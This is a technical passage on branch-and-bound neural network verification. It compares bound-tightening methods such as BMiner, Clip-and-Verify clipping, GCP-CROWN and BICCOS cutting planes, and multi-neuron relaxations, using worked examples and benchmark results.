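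*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a tool that saves time by skipping subproblems. On most paths through the tree, the bound rises with nearly every split until it passes 0. A verifier normally computes every bound on the path, although only the point where the bound turns positive matters for the proof. BMiner estimates where that point is, makes several splits at once and bounds only the result. If the bound is -1 at the start and -0.8 after two splits, it has risen by 0.1 per split, so BMiner next tries the subproblem ten splits deep. It then searches backwards or forwards for the exact point, and afterwards deals with the branches it passed.

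This works only if the bounds rise fairly steadily. A split in α,β-CROWN can lower the bound, but Ren and colleagues found that on four of five networks, at least 97% of paths had no such drop. On the fifth, 72% of paths had none.

They compared the tools on 500 image queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
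| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| BMiner | 373 | 12 | 115 |

Oliva found by far the most violations but proved the fewest properties, so the best order depends on which answer the user expects. BMiner took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. In the worst case, when it overshot and had to go back, it took up to 17% more. Ren and colleagues ran the tests on an eight-core machine and don't mention a GPU. The savings could be smaller on a GPU, which can bound many of the skipped subproblems in the same batch.

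## How are hidden-layer bounds tightened during the search?

In the small network, splitting neuron b did not help because neuron a kept its old limits of -1 and 1. But requiring b to be at least 0 also makes a active, so a verifier that updated a's limits after the split could finish the proof without splitting a. In a large network, every subproblem has thousands of such limits, and updating them all can take more time than it saves.

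### What the limits control

The upper line over an unstable neuron has slope u/(u - l). Its height at z = 0, u|l|/(u - l), is also its largest gap from the ReLU curve. For neuron a, with limits of -1 and 1, the slope and height are both 0.5. If u falls to 0.5, both fall to 1/3. If the limits rule out one sign, the gap disappears and there is one fewer neuron to split, which halves the worst-case number of subproblems.

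Wang and colleagues solved the same triangle LP with hidden-layer bounds from three methods. On a digit classifier, the LP verified 0.5% of the images with bounds from an early propagation method, 3.5% with bounds from CROWN and 14% with bounds from α-CROWN. On a classifier of small colour photographs, it verified 35%, 36% and 36%, so the benefit of tighter bounds depends heavily on the network.

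Most verifiers compute hidden-layer bounds once, before the search, and afterwards change only the bounds of the neurons they split. The other bounds remain valid but don't get tighter as the region shrinks. *Clip-and-Verify* describes a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. At that rate, 10,000 subproblems would take about 28 hours.

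### Tuning every layer together

β-CROWN can compute hidden-layer limits in the same way as the bound on f, with separate slopes α′ and multipliers β′ for each limit. The bound on f depends on all these limits, so gradient ascent on f can adjust every α′ and β′ along with α and β.

As with α-CROWN, this joint optimisation can give a tighter bound than an LP with fixed hidden-layer bounds. The joint problem is not concave, so the ascent may stop at a poor solution, but the bound is still sound.

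Tightening hidden-layer bounds is difficult because of the number of variables. In a network with L layers of d neurons, this number grows with L²d² if every bound has its own slopes, and with L²d if all neurons in a layer share one set.

Wang and colleagues found that, even with sharing, joint optimisation took too much computation to repeat in every round of the search. They measured its effect on the three CIFAR-10 classifiers from the splitting experiments.

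| Network | Average time without joint optimisation | With joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 139.8 s | 118.2 s |
| Wide | 91.0 s | 78.3 s |
| Deep | 5.2 s | 5.7 s |

On Deep, the average number of branches fell from 100 to 41, but the queries were so easy that the extra tuning took more time than the avoided branches would have.

Joint optimisation would not help with neuron a, because in Wang and colleagues' formula only splits in earlier layers affect a neuron's bounds, and b is in the same layer as a.

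### Shrinking the input box

*Clip-and-Verify* instead turns what the search has learned into linear constraints on the input. Its simpler method, relaxed clipping, uses each constraint to shrink the input box. Suppose the constraint is g·x + h ≤ 0, where g is a list of coefficients and h a constant. To find the new limit for input i, the verifier gives every other input the value in the box that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy. If m is the resulting minimum of the other terms gⱼxⱼ, then

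gᵢxᵢ + m + h ≤ 0.

xᵢ can be at most -(m + h)/gᵢ if gᵢ is positive, and must be at least that value if gᵢ is negative. The verifier keeps the old limit wherever it is tighter. For a single constraint, this gives the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs, and the computation grows linearly with the number of input variables.

The verifier then updates the hidden-layer bounds without a new backward pass. For each neuron, it has stored two linear functions of the input from the first pass, one that bounds the neuron's value from below and one that bounds it from above. It only has to find the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper function over the smaller box. In the network where a full update took 10 seconds, this takes 0.3 seconds.

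These steps complete the proof for the small network after the split on b.

| | b ≥ 0 | b < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped range of x | 0.5 to 1 | -1 to 0.5 |
| New limits for a | 0.5 and 1, so a is active | -1 and 0.5 |
| Line below f | x - 0.4 | 0.6 - (x + 1)/3 |
| Lower bound | 0.1, at x = 0.5 | 0.1, at x = 0.5 |

Both branches are proved, with no multipliers to tune. Clipping only the range of x would give a bound of -0.15 in each branch, the same as the best β gives. The new limits on a raise the bound by another 0.25. In the second branch a is still unstable, but its upper line now meets the ReLU curve at x = 0.5, where the minimum lies.

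Clipping can also expose contradictory splits. If a is negative and b is at least 0, clipping lowers the upper limit for x to 0 and raises the lower limit to 0.5, so the verifier can discard the branch immediately.

When there are several constraints, the verifier applies each one to the original box in parallel and keeps the tightest limits. Applying them one after another can shrink the box further, but the result depends on the order. Suppose inputs p and q both lie between 0 and 1, with the constraints p ≤ 0.5 and q ≤ p. Applying p ≤ 0.5 first limits both inputs to 0.5, but applying q ≤ p first leaves q's upper limit at 1, because p could still be 1 at that point.

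Stored lines still come from the old relaxation, which can limit how much a smaller box improves the bounds. For example, the second-layer neuron with input ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) equals 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5. With the slopes that were best for the whole range, its stored lower line is flat at -0.25, so a smaller box cannot improve it. With a slope of 1 for a, the stored line would be 0.75x - 0.25. Its minimum is -1 over the whole range but 0.125 after clipping to x ≥ 0.5, which is enough to prove the neuron active. A new backward pass would find the exact value of 0.5.

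### Where the constraints come from

When the verifier splits the input, the constraint comes from the linear lower bound on f, f ≥ A·x + C. The property holds wherever A·x + C > 0, so any violation must lie where A·x + C ≤ 0, and the verifier can clip away the rest of the box. Without clipping, it would use the linear bound only to compute its minimum over the box.

On the small network, CROWN with its fixed slope rule needed two cuts. With clipping, it needs none if it recomputes the bounds over the remaining range after each clip.

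| Range of x | Line below f | Lower bound | Range still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 to 1 | 0.1 - 0.5x | -0.4 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 0.2 to 1 | x - 0.4 | -0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 - x | 0.2 | none |

α-CROWN's first line is flat at -0.15. This is a tighter bound than -0.4, but the line is below 0 everywhere and so cannot clip anything.

In practice, the verifier cuts each box in half first and then clips both halves with the line from the parent. This order helps when the line runs diagonally through the box. For example, if p and q lie between 0 and 1 and the open part is p + q ≤ 1, the smallest box around the open part is still the original box. After a cut at p = 0.5, the half with larger p can be clipped to q ≤ 0.5.

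When the verifier splits neurons, each split provides a constraint. A neuron z in a later layer is not a linear function of the input, so the condition z ≥ 0 doesn't translate directly into a linear constraint. But the verifier has stored a linear upper bound on z, which must be at least 0 whenever z is. For z ≤ 0, it uses the linear lower bound, which must be at most 0. These constraints never remove an input that belongs to the branch, though they may keep some that don't. Each further split adds another constraint, so the box can keep shrinking along a path through the tree.

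The same reasoning applies to splits at values other than 0, which makes clipping usable for networks with other activation functions.

### Bounding one neuron exactly

A box is often a poor fit for the region that remains. *Clip-and-Verify* illustrates this with two inputs, x₁ between -1 and 2 and x₂ between -2 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- z₁ = x₁ - 7x₂ + 6
- z₂ = 5x₁ - x₂ - 7

Before any split, z₂ can be as high as 5. In the branch where z₁ ≤ 0, relaxed clipping lowers the upper limit of x₁ to 1 and raises the lower limit of x₂ to 5/7. Within these limits, the largest z₂ is about -2.71, at the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5/7. But that corner violates z₁ ≤ 0, so the true maximum in this branch is lower.

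Complete clipping finds the true maximum by applying the constraint directly to the neuron's bound. This is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem, which a greedy method solves. The method starts with the inputs that make z₂ largest, then adjusts them to satisfy the constraint while lowering z₂ as little as possible.

1. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = -2, z₂ is 5 but z₁ is 22, which is 22 too high.
2. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers z₁ by 7 and z₂ by 1, a cost of 1/7 per unit of repair. Lowering x₁ by 1 lowers z₁ by 1 and z₂ by 5, a cost of 5 per unit.
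3. The method uses the cheaper repair first and raises x₂ to its limit of 1. Now z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 2.
4. It then lowers x₁ from 2 to 1. This brings z₁ to 0 and z₂ to -3, the true maximum.

Both methods prove the second neuron inactive here, but complete clipping gives the tighter limit.

The GPU version works with a multiplier β instead, as β-CROWN does. To find the lowest value of a stored line w·x + c under the constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, it maximises

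D(β) = (w + βg)·x₀ - Σⱼ |wⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh

over β ≥ 0, where x₀ is the centre of the box and εⱼ is half its width along input j. The slope of D can change only at the breakpoints β = -wⱼ/gⱼ, where a coefficient wⱼ + βgⱼ is 0. The verifier sorts these to find the peak (or uses β = 0 if D never rises). For an upper limit, it applies the same method to the negative of the upper line. In the example, the breakpoints are 1/7 and 5, the same as the two repair costs, and the best β is 5. With n inputs, the sorting takes time proportional to n log n.

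With several constraints, the verifier goes through the list once, adjusting one multiplier at a time, and the resulting bound may be looser than the LP's. The order of the constraints affects the result here too, so the verifier can start with those whose boundaries pass closest to the centre of the box. In a test on one collision-avoidance query, this ordering further tightened about 4% of the bounds that clipping had improved.

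*Clip-and-Verify* compares clipping with Gurobi's LP solver on the same query. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round and had an average error of 0.00085. Gurobi, limited to ten steps, took 2.47 seconds and had an average error of 0.0007. Solving the LPs fully took only slightly longer, at 2.50 seconds, because most of the time went into setting up each problem. Google's PDLP, a solver suited to very large LPs, was even slower with ten steps and failed to return a valid bound in 48% of calls.

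### Fewer subproblems, but more work on each

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team lists clipping as its new feature for that year. The results below are for input splitting on three competition benchmarks: stability of neural controllers (lsnc), collision avoidance (acasxu) and networks used in computer systems (nn4sys). Relaxed clipping is applied after each split, and the complete version uses both clipping methods.

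| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 115 s | 40 |
| | relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s | 40 |
| | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 40 |
| acasxu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s | 138 |
| | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s | 139 |
| | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 139 |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 194 |
| | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 194 |
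| | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 194 |

The paper's headline figure, a 96% reduction in subproblems, comes from the lsnc benchmark. Time fell by only 27% there, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, complete clipping removed only 7% more subproblems than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long, which made it slower than no clipping.

On acasxu, the gains came mainly from a few hard queries. One query timed out without clipping and took 7 seconds with complete clipping. On the simpler queries, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems, but the average time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

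The benefit of clipping is clearest on control problems that previously could not be verified. *Clip-and-Verify* tested two stability properties of a simulated quadrotor with a three-day limit. Without clipping, both runs timed out. Relaxed clipping proved the first property in 58 hours, and complete clipping proved it in 22. Only complete clipping proved the second property, which covers a larger region. That proof took 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

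Neuron splitting gave smaller but consistent gains on four sets of image queries. The upper limit is the most queries any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | Verified by β-CROWN | With clipping | Upper limit | Subproblems per query | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 29 | 30,950 | 20,191 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network | 60 | 63 | 72 | 2,106 | 478 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 168 | 1,536 | 153 |
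| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 157 | 831 | 188 |

Adding clipping to a verifier that already used cutting planes also let it verify one to ten more queries per benchmark. On a small vision Transformer, the share of verified queries rose from 59% to 61%, and the average time fell from 22 to 11 seconds.

For these networks, the verifier applies complete clipping only to some neurons in each layer and relaxed clipping to the rest. It selects the neurons with the largest estimated penalty from their upper line, which is one part of the BaBSR score. A test on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix supports refining only some of the neurons.

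| Neurons refined per layer | Verified | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.2 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.2 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.8 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.2 s |

Refining every neuron gave by far the smallest trees but doubled the time and caused a timeout. On TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, refining 20 neurons per layer was also faster than refining 10 or all of them. For the controllers in lsnc, however, the total time fell steadily as the verifier refined more neurons, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 seconds with all.

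## What do cutting planes add, and what do they cost?

Clipping tightens the limits of individual neurons, but each unstable neuron is still relaxed separately, with its own triangle. In the small network, the LP reached -0.15 by combining ReLU(a) = 0.75 with ReLU(b) = 0 at x = 0.5. Each value lies inside its neuron's triangle, but no input produces both. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that can rule out such combinations.

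### One cut proves the example

In the small network, a is always 0.5 larger than b. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so for every x

ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5.

The LP's solution violates this inequality, because 0.75 - 0 is more than 0.5. To use the cut in bound propagation, the verifier treats it like a split constraint and adds γ(ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) - 0.5) to f, for some γ ≥ 0. With γ = 1,

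f ≥ 0.6 - ReLU(a) + 2 ReLU(b) + (ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) - 0.5) = 0.1 + ReLU(b).

ReLU(b) is never negative, so f is at least 0.1. This is the true minimum, and the proof needs no split. The two ReLU(a) terms cancel, so the loose upper line over neuron a no longer matters.

| γ | Best lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | -0.15 |
| 0.5 | -0.025 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | -0.15 |

Any γ between 0.6 and 1.2 gives a bound above 0, so gradient ascent doesn't have to find the best value.

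Finding the cut is harder. An ordinary backward pass could show only that ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) is at most 0.75. Proving a bound of 0.5 takes two cases. If a is active, the difference is x - ReLU(b), which is at most x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5. If a is inactive, the difference is at most 0. The cut stores the result of this case analysis, and the verifier can reuse it in every subproblem. The cut speeds up verification if finding and applying it takes less time than the splits it saves.

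### General cuts in the backward pass

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended β-CROWN to handle any linear cut. Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts inequalities of the form

h·z + g·y + q·s ≤ d,

where z lists the inputs of the neurons, y their outputs, and s the 0/1 indicators from the mixed-integer program (1 for active, 0 for inactive). The neurons can come from any layers. Suppose the backward pass has reached f ≥ w·y + c. Each part of the cut then changes the pass in a different way.

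| Part of the cut | Effect with multiplier γ |
|---|---|
| Outputs, g·y | The coefficients w become w + γg before the pass chooses upper and lower lines |
| Inputs, h·z | The pass adds γh to the coefficients of z, just as β does for a split |
| Indicators, q·s | The slopes of the upper lines change |
| Constant, d | The bound falls by γd |

β-CROWN's split constraints are the special case where each cut contains a single z. If every multiplier is 0, the cuts have no effect.

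Earlier bound propagation methods had no indicators, so GCP-CROWN needs a rule for removing them. For an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient w, the upper line normally has the slope u/(u - l). An indicator with coefficient q in the cut changes this slope to

(u - γq/|w|)/(u - l),

which the method keeps between 0 and 1. If w is positive, the pass uses the lower line as before and assumes whichever value of s gives the lower bound.

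Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes α, and it can again stop at any step. Unlike β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN may miss the LP's optimum even with the best α and γ, because its rule chooses each upper line without considering the effect on the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues note that tuning these lines as well would close the gap.

### Cuts from a solver on the CPU

Mixed-integer solvers have generated cuts for decades. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver, given hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN, could resolve some queries that the specialised verifiers could not. It explored far fewer branches because its cuts had tightened the relaxation before branching began.

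GCP-CROWN uses the solver only to generate cuts. The solver runs on the CPU with its own branching turned off, while the GPU does the search.

1. The program starts one solver for each output label it has to rule out.
2. The GPU begins branch-and-bound at once, without waiting for cuts.
3. In every round, the search collects any new cuts and uses them in its bounds.

The solver derives its cuts from the original query, before any splits, so they are valid in every subproblem. If it finds none, the search continues as ordinary β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues used CPLEX because Gurobi, which is usually faster on these problems, cannot export its cuts.

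The parallel design also changes the order of the search. When the pool holds more subproblems than fit in a batch, GCP-CROWN takes those with the highest bounds first. These are the easiest and may need few or no cuts. Processing them first gives the solver time to find stronger cuts for the hard ones. For the same reason, the program starts with the easiest labels.

### Results with solver cuts

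Zhang and colleagues tested the method on oval20, which has 100 queries for each of the three CIFAR-10 networks from the comparison of splitting rules, with a one-hour limit. The solver in the table is Gurobi using hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN.

| Network | Method | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3 |
| Base | Solver | 336 s | 8,523 | 3 |
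| Base | GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s | 2,581 | 0 |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 78 s | 116,913 | 2 |
| Wide | Solver | 204 s | 2,030 | 0 |
| Wide | GCP-CROWN | 3.0 s | 2,095 | 0 |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 5.7 s | 41 | 0 |
| Deep | Solver | 77 s | 1,364 | 0 |
| Deep | GCP-CROWN | 3.9 s | 111 | 0 |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to settle all 300 queries. On Base, most of the 29-fold speedup came from the three queries on which β-CROWN timed out, so the gain on a typical query was much smaller.

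The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 queries, and an attack found violations for three of them. GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the remaining 27, while the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11 and the solver alone proved 15. On a set of 72 queries about residual networks, it proved 63, compared with 58 for the competition version of α,β-CROWN. The solver alone proved only 46 of these. (The competition tools ran on different machines.)

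On oval21, the cuts rarely finished a proof by themselves. Each query involves nine wrong labels, which makes 270 properties in total, and α-CROWN left 39 of them undecided. The solver supplied an average of 1,683 cuts for these. Before any split, the cuts raised the bound by 0.51 on average, from a starting point of -2.54, and they proved four of the 39 properties without branching. For the rest, the benefit had to come during the search, where the same cuts tighten every subproblem.

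Almost all of the cuts were of kinds that earlier bound propagation methods could not handle. Of the 65,647 cuts, 99.5% linked neurons in different layers, and all contained at least one indicator variable.

The solver limits how far this method scales. For networks with roughly 5 to 30 million parameters, CPLEX could not solve even the first LP in 200 seconds, according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. On the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, CPLEX produced no cuts, so GCP-CROWN proved no more queries than β-CROWN and took three to four seconds longer on average.

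### Cuts from subproblems already proved

That paper introduces BICCOS, which gets its cuts from the search and needs no solver. Ordinary branch-and-bound makes no further use of a subproblem after proving it. BICCOS records which combination of splits led to the proof and excludes that combination everywhere else.

In the small network, suppose the search reaches the empty subproblem where b is at least 0 and a is negative. Discarding it shows that if b is active, a must be active too. In terms of the indicators, this is

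s_b - s_a ≤ 0.

In general, BICCOS adds up the indicators of the neurons that the path split as active, subtracts those of the neurons it split as inactive, and requires the result to be at most the number of active splits minus 1. The excluded combination of phases for these neurons is the only one that violates this inequality.

Such a cut can exclude real inputs, as long as f is above 0 for every input it excludes. The resulting bound holds for every possible violation but not necessarily for every input. This is enough for a proof, because a violation would have f at or below 0, and a bound above 0 rules that out.

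The cut above doesn't help the small network by itself. In the LP's solution at x = 0.5, s_a is 0.75 and s_b can be 0, so the solution satisfies the cut and the bound before any split stays at -0.15. In bound propagation, a positive multiplier would steepen a's upper line and lower the bound, so the best multiplier is 0.

The cut also doesn't help elsewhere in the same tree, because every other open subproblem lies on the opposite side of at least one of the cut's splits. If b is negative, for example, s_b is 0 and the inequality already holds. This is true of any cut taken unchanged from a path in the tree, so BICCOS has to shorten its cuts or take them from a different tree.

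### Shorter cuts and several trees

A proof often doesn't need every split on its path. In the small network, the condition that a is negative is enough on its own, because f is then 0.6. If the verifier drops the split on b, the cut becomes

s_a ≥ 1,

which means that a must be active in any violation. With a multiplier of 1, this cut turns a's upper line into the exact line x. The bound before any split rises to 0.1, which completes the proof.

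To decide which splits to drop, BICCOS scores each one by how much the bound rose when the search made that split.

1. Keep every split whose multiplier is positive, since it contributes to the current bound.
2. Among the others, drop those whose scores fall in the lower half of the scores on the path.
3. Bound the subproblem again with only the remaining splits.
4. If the bound is still high enough for a proof, add the shorter cut to the shared list.

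In the small network, this rule would keep the split on b, because bound propagation needs a positive multiplier for b to discard the empty subproblem. BICCOS can repeat these steps to shorten a cut further, but in the tests it made only one attempt per cut, during the first 40 rounds of the search. It also merges cuts where possible. For example, if one cut forbids c and d from both being active, and another forbids c from being active while d is inactive, they merge into a single cut that requires c to be inactive.

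BICCOS searches the tree level by level because shorter paths produce shorter cuts. It can also begin with several shallow trees that make different splits. In the small network, splitting a first proves the negative half immediately and gives the cut s_a ≥ 1. Adding this cut to a tree that splits b first raises the bounds of both branches from -0.15 to 0.1.

In the tests, this opening phase lasted five rounds. Each round split the 50 subproblems with the highest bounds into 400 new ones. BICCOS then kept only the tree it had expanded most often, but retained all the cuts.

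All subproblems share one list of cuts, although each has its own splits. The original GCP-CROWN formula didn't handle indicators that a split has fixed at 0 or 1. BICCOS extends the formula to treat these indicators as constants, so the program doesn't have to rewrite the cuts for each subproblem.

### Results on large networks

The table shows how many queries each method proved. The upper limit is the most that any verifier could prove.

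| Benchmark | Upper limit | β-CROWN | With solver cuts | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 29 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 95 | 70 | 69 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 168 | 119 | 119 | 125 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 157 | 135 | 134 | 140 |

On the two 2024 benchmarks, BICCOS proved five or six more queries than β-CROWN, about the same gain as clipping gave. Solver cuts remain important on the smaller oval22 networks, where BICCOS proved 26 queries with them and 22 without them, three fewer than GCP-CROWN with solver cuts.

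BICCOS generated only 100 to 200 cuts of its own per hard query. On CIFAR-100, these cuts reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,886 to 1,465. On TinyImageNet, they reduced it only from 907 to 903, but the average time fell from 29 to 14 seconds, so fewer subproblems can't explain the speedup there.

The BICCOS paper also tests its cuts in a mixed-integer solver, so that the GPU does not affect the comparison. The solver with these cuts was faster on all four benchmarks tested than Venus2, a verifier that adds its own cuts about dependencies between neurons.

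The evidence for using several trees is weaker. The paper attributes a significant improvement to this step, but adding it to the basic version of BICCOS raised the number of proved queries on only two of ten benchmarks, lowered it on four and made no difference on the other four. All the tested versions of BICCOS shortened their cuts, so the results don't isolate the effect of shortening. The case for shortening depends on the argument that unshortened cuts have no effect in their own tree.

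Searching several trees takes about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds over a long search. This extra time matters little on a query that runs for minutes, but with a short time limit, the run may end before the cuts have saved any time.

### Constraints on groups of neurons

A cut that links the inputs and outputs of several neurons is also called a multi-neuron constraint. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, published a few months before GCP-CROWN, introduced MN-BaB, a verifier that uses such constraints on the GPU. It computes them for groups of neurons in the same layer and adds them to the backward pass with multipliers, as in the example. Because these constraints contain no indicators, they are less general than GCP-CROWN's cuts, but they can still overcome the single-neuron barrier.

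MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose its splits. A large multiplier means the constraint strongly affects the bound, so the verifier gives higher scores to neurons in such constraints. It then divides each neuron's score by the estimated computation needed to split it.

The paper tests these components on a residual network called ResNet6-A, using the first 100 images. After an attack, 75 images remained on which a verifier might be able to prove the network robust.

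| Splitting rule | Multi-neuron constraints | Images verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | no | 30 | 0.4 s |
| No splitting | yes | 39 | 13.2 s |
| BaBSR | no | 42 | 247 s |
| BaBSR | yes | 47 | 213 s |
| MN-BaB's own rule | yes | 55 | 171 s |

Without splitting, adding the constraints verified nine more images but took 33 times as long. During the search, the constraints reduced the number of subproblems per property by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With BaBSR, however, the average time fell by only 14%, partly because each bound took longer to compute and partly because runs that time out with or without the constraints dominate the average. The new splitting rule added eight verified images, more than the five added by the constraints.

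β-CROWN verified 52 images on this network. The largest relative gain over it, 28%, was on a deeper network, where MN-BaB verified 23 images and β-CROWN 18. On a more heavily regularised version of ResNet6-A, both verified 67, although MN-BaB was faster. The paper concludes that multi-neuron constraints help most on larger, less regularised networks, where a single split achieves little.

Zhang and colleagues later ran MN-BaB on oval21, where it proved 10 queries and GCP-CROWN proved 23. Cuts that span several layers may explain part of this difference, but the two verifiers also differ in other ways.

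### Choosing a few neurons

Computing constraints for a whole network can take longer than the search they are meant to shorten. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* therefore computes them for only two or three neurons at a time, all in the same layer. It selects the neurons with a score adapted from a splitting rule, on the assumption that neurons worth splitting are also worth a tighter relaxation.

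The method constructs each constraint by case analysis. For two ReLU neurons, it bounds the same expression in each of the four combinations of phases and keeps the weakest bound, which therefore holds in all four. On the small network, this gives the cut from the start of this section.

| Phases | Range of x | Largest ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Only a active | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
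| Only b active | none | - |
| Both inactive | -1 to 0 | 0 |

The number of constraints grows quickly with the size of the group. Each neuron's term can enter with a plus sign, with a minus sign or not at all. Counting only combinations with at least two terms, there are 4 constraints for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

The paper tests the method in Marabou on a CPU, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou uses the constraints once, to tighten the bounds before the search, and then continues with ordinary bound propagation.

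| Activation functions | Queries | No constraints | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| Other | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |

Adding constraints for a few neurons raised the number of solved queries from 202 to 301, but adding them for nearly all neurons lowered it to 94. About two thirds of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where solved queries rose from 33 to 98. The extra constraints slowed many easy queries that didn't need them.

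In one case, a network with products and a softmax function, adding more constraints solved more queries. Using nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, whereas using a few solved 29, but the average time per solved query rose from 54 seconds to 6,485.

### Implications between neurons

BICCOS must prove a subproblem before it can infer a cut from it. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead pauses the search and simulates splits, as lookahead branching does, but uses them to collect implications rather than to choose a split.

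1. Fix one unstable neuron as active and update the bounds with a single quick pass. Then do the same with the neuron inactive.
2. If one phase turns out to be impossible, record that the neuron always has the other phase.
3. Otherwise, record every other neuron that the new bounds force into one phase.
4. Repeat for all unstable neurons.

One such implication is "if b is active, a is active", which also means that if a is inactive, b is inactive. Together, the implications form a graph. Before bounding a subproblem, the verifier uses a logical satisfiability (SAT) solver to check whether the subproblem's splits contradict the graph. If they do, the verifier discards the subproblem without computing a bound. Otherwise, it fixes any further phases that the graph implies.

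The graph can also shorten BICCOS cuts. Suppose a cut excludes the combination of a active, b active and a third neuron inactive. Since a must be active whenever b is, the verifier can drop a from the cut. If the graph can't shorten a cut, the verifier adds the cut's splits one at a time, computing new bounds after each, until the combination becomes impossible.

The simulated splits can also tighten hidden-layer bounds. Every input makes the split neuron either active or inactive, so the looser of the two resulting bounds holds for all inputs. For a second-layer neuron with input ReLU(a) - ReLU(b), this lowers the upper bound from 0.75 to 0.5.

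In α,β-CROWN, which already used BICCOS, these additions gave small but consistent gains. Time and subproblems in the table are averages.

| Network | Proved before | Proved after | Time before | Time after | Subproblems before | Subproblems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 5.1 s | 4.3 s | 2,447 | 1,583 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 13.3 s | 10.1 s | 4,434 | 2,713 |
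| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 17.9 s | 16.1 s | 9,096 | 2,652 |
| TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 31.0 s | 30.0 s | 1,684 | 1,763 |

The simulated splits took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time. The paper's headline gain of 34% comes from Marabou, which proved 137 properties of digit classifiers, up from 102, and spent 19% of its time on the simulated splits. On a set of language queries, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer violations, probably because the additions changed the order of the search.

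An implication in the graph and a cut can express the same fact, but the SAT solver can use the implication only after a split has fixed the phase of one of its neurons. The cut enters the bound computation as a linear inequality, so it can also tighten the bounds of subproblems where none of its neurons have been split.

### Tighter bounds or more subproblems per second?

If cuts make each bound take four times as long, they have to remove more than three quarters of the subproblems to save time. In a full binary tree, that means removing two levels of splitting from every path. This is a modest reduction for a deep tree, but a query that needs only a few splits has few subproblems to remove.

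Dividing the average number of subproblems by the average time gives a rough idea of the exchange in practice. (These times include starting up and finding the cuts or implications.)

| Addition | Network | Subproblems | Subproblems per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver cuts | oval20 Base | -99% | 1,760 to 630 | -97% |
| Solver cuts | oval20 Wide | -98% | 1,490 to 690 | -96% |
| Implications | CNN-A-Mix | -39% | 330 to 270 | -24% |
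| Implications | CNN-B-Adv | -71% | 510 to 160 | -10% |

On the oval20 networks, the search with cutting planes ran at between a third and a half of its former speed but had to do about a fiftieth of the work or less. On CNN-B-Adv, it also slowed to about a third of its former speed, which cancelled most of the benefit of the smaller search. The search slows partly because each bound takes longer to compute and partly because a smaller tree fills fewer GPU batches.

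The best choice therefore depends on the query, and the size of the tree isn't known in advance. By default, BICCOS chooses whether to add solver cuts and search several trees based on the size of the network and of the problem. This automatic version verified the most queries on most benchmarks, but not all. For one network that classifies digits, an attack found violations for 47 of 200 images, and the basic version verified the other 153. The automatic version verified 151 of them and took more than twice as long on average.

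## How did these verifiers come to lead exact verification?

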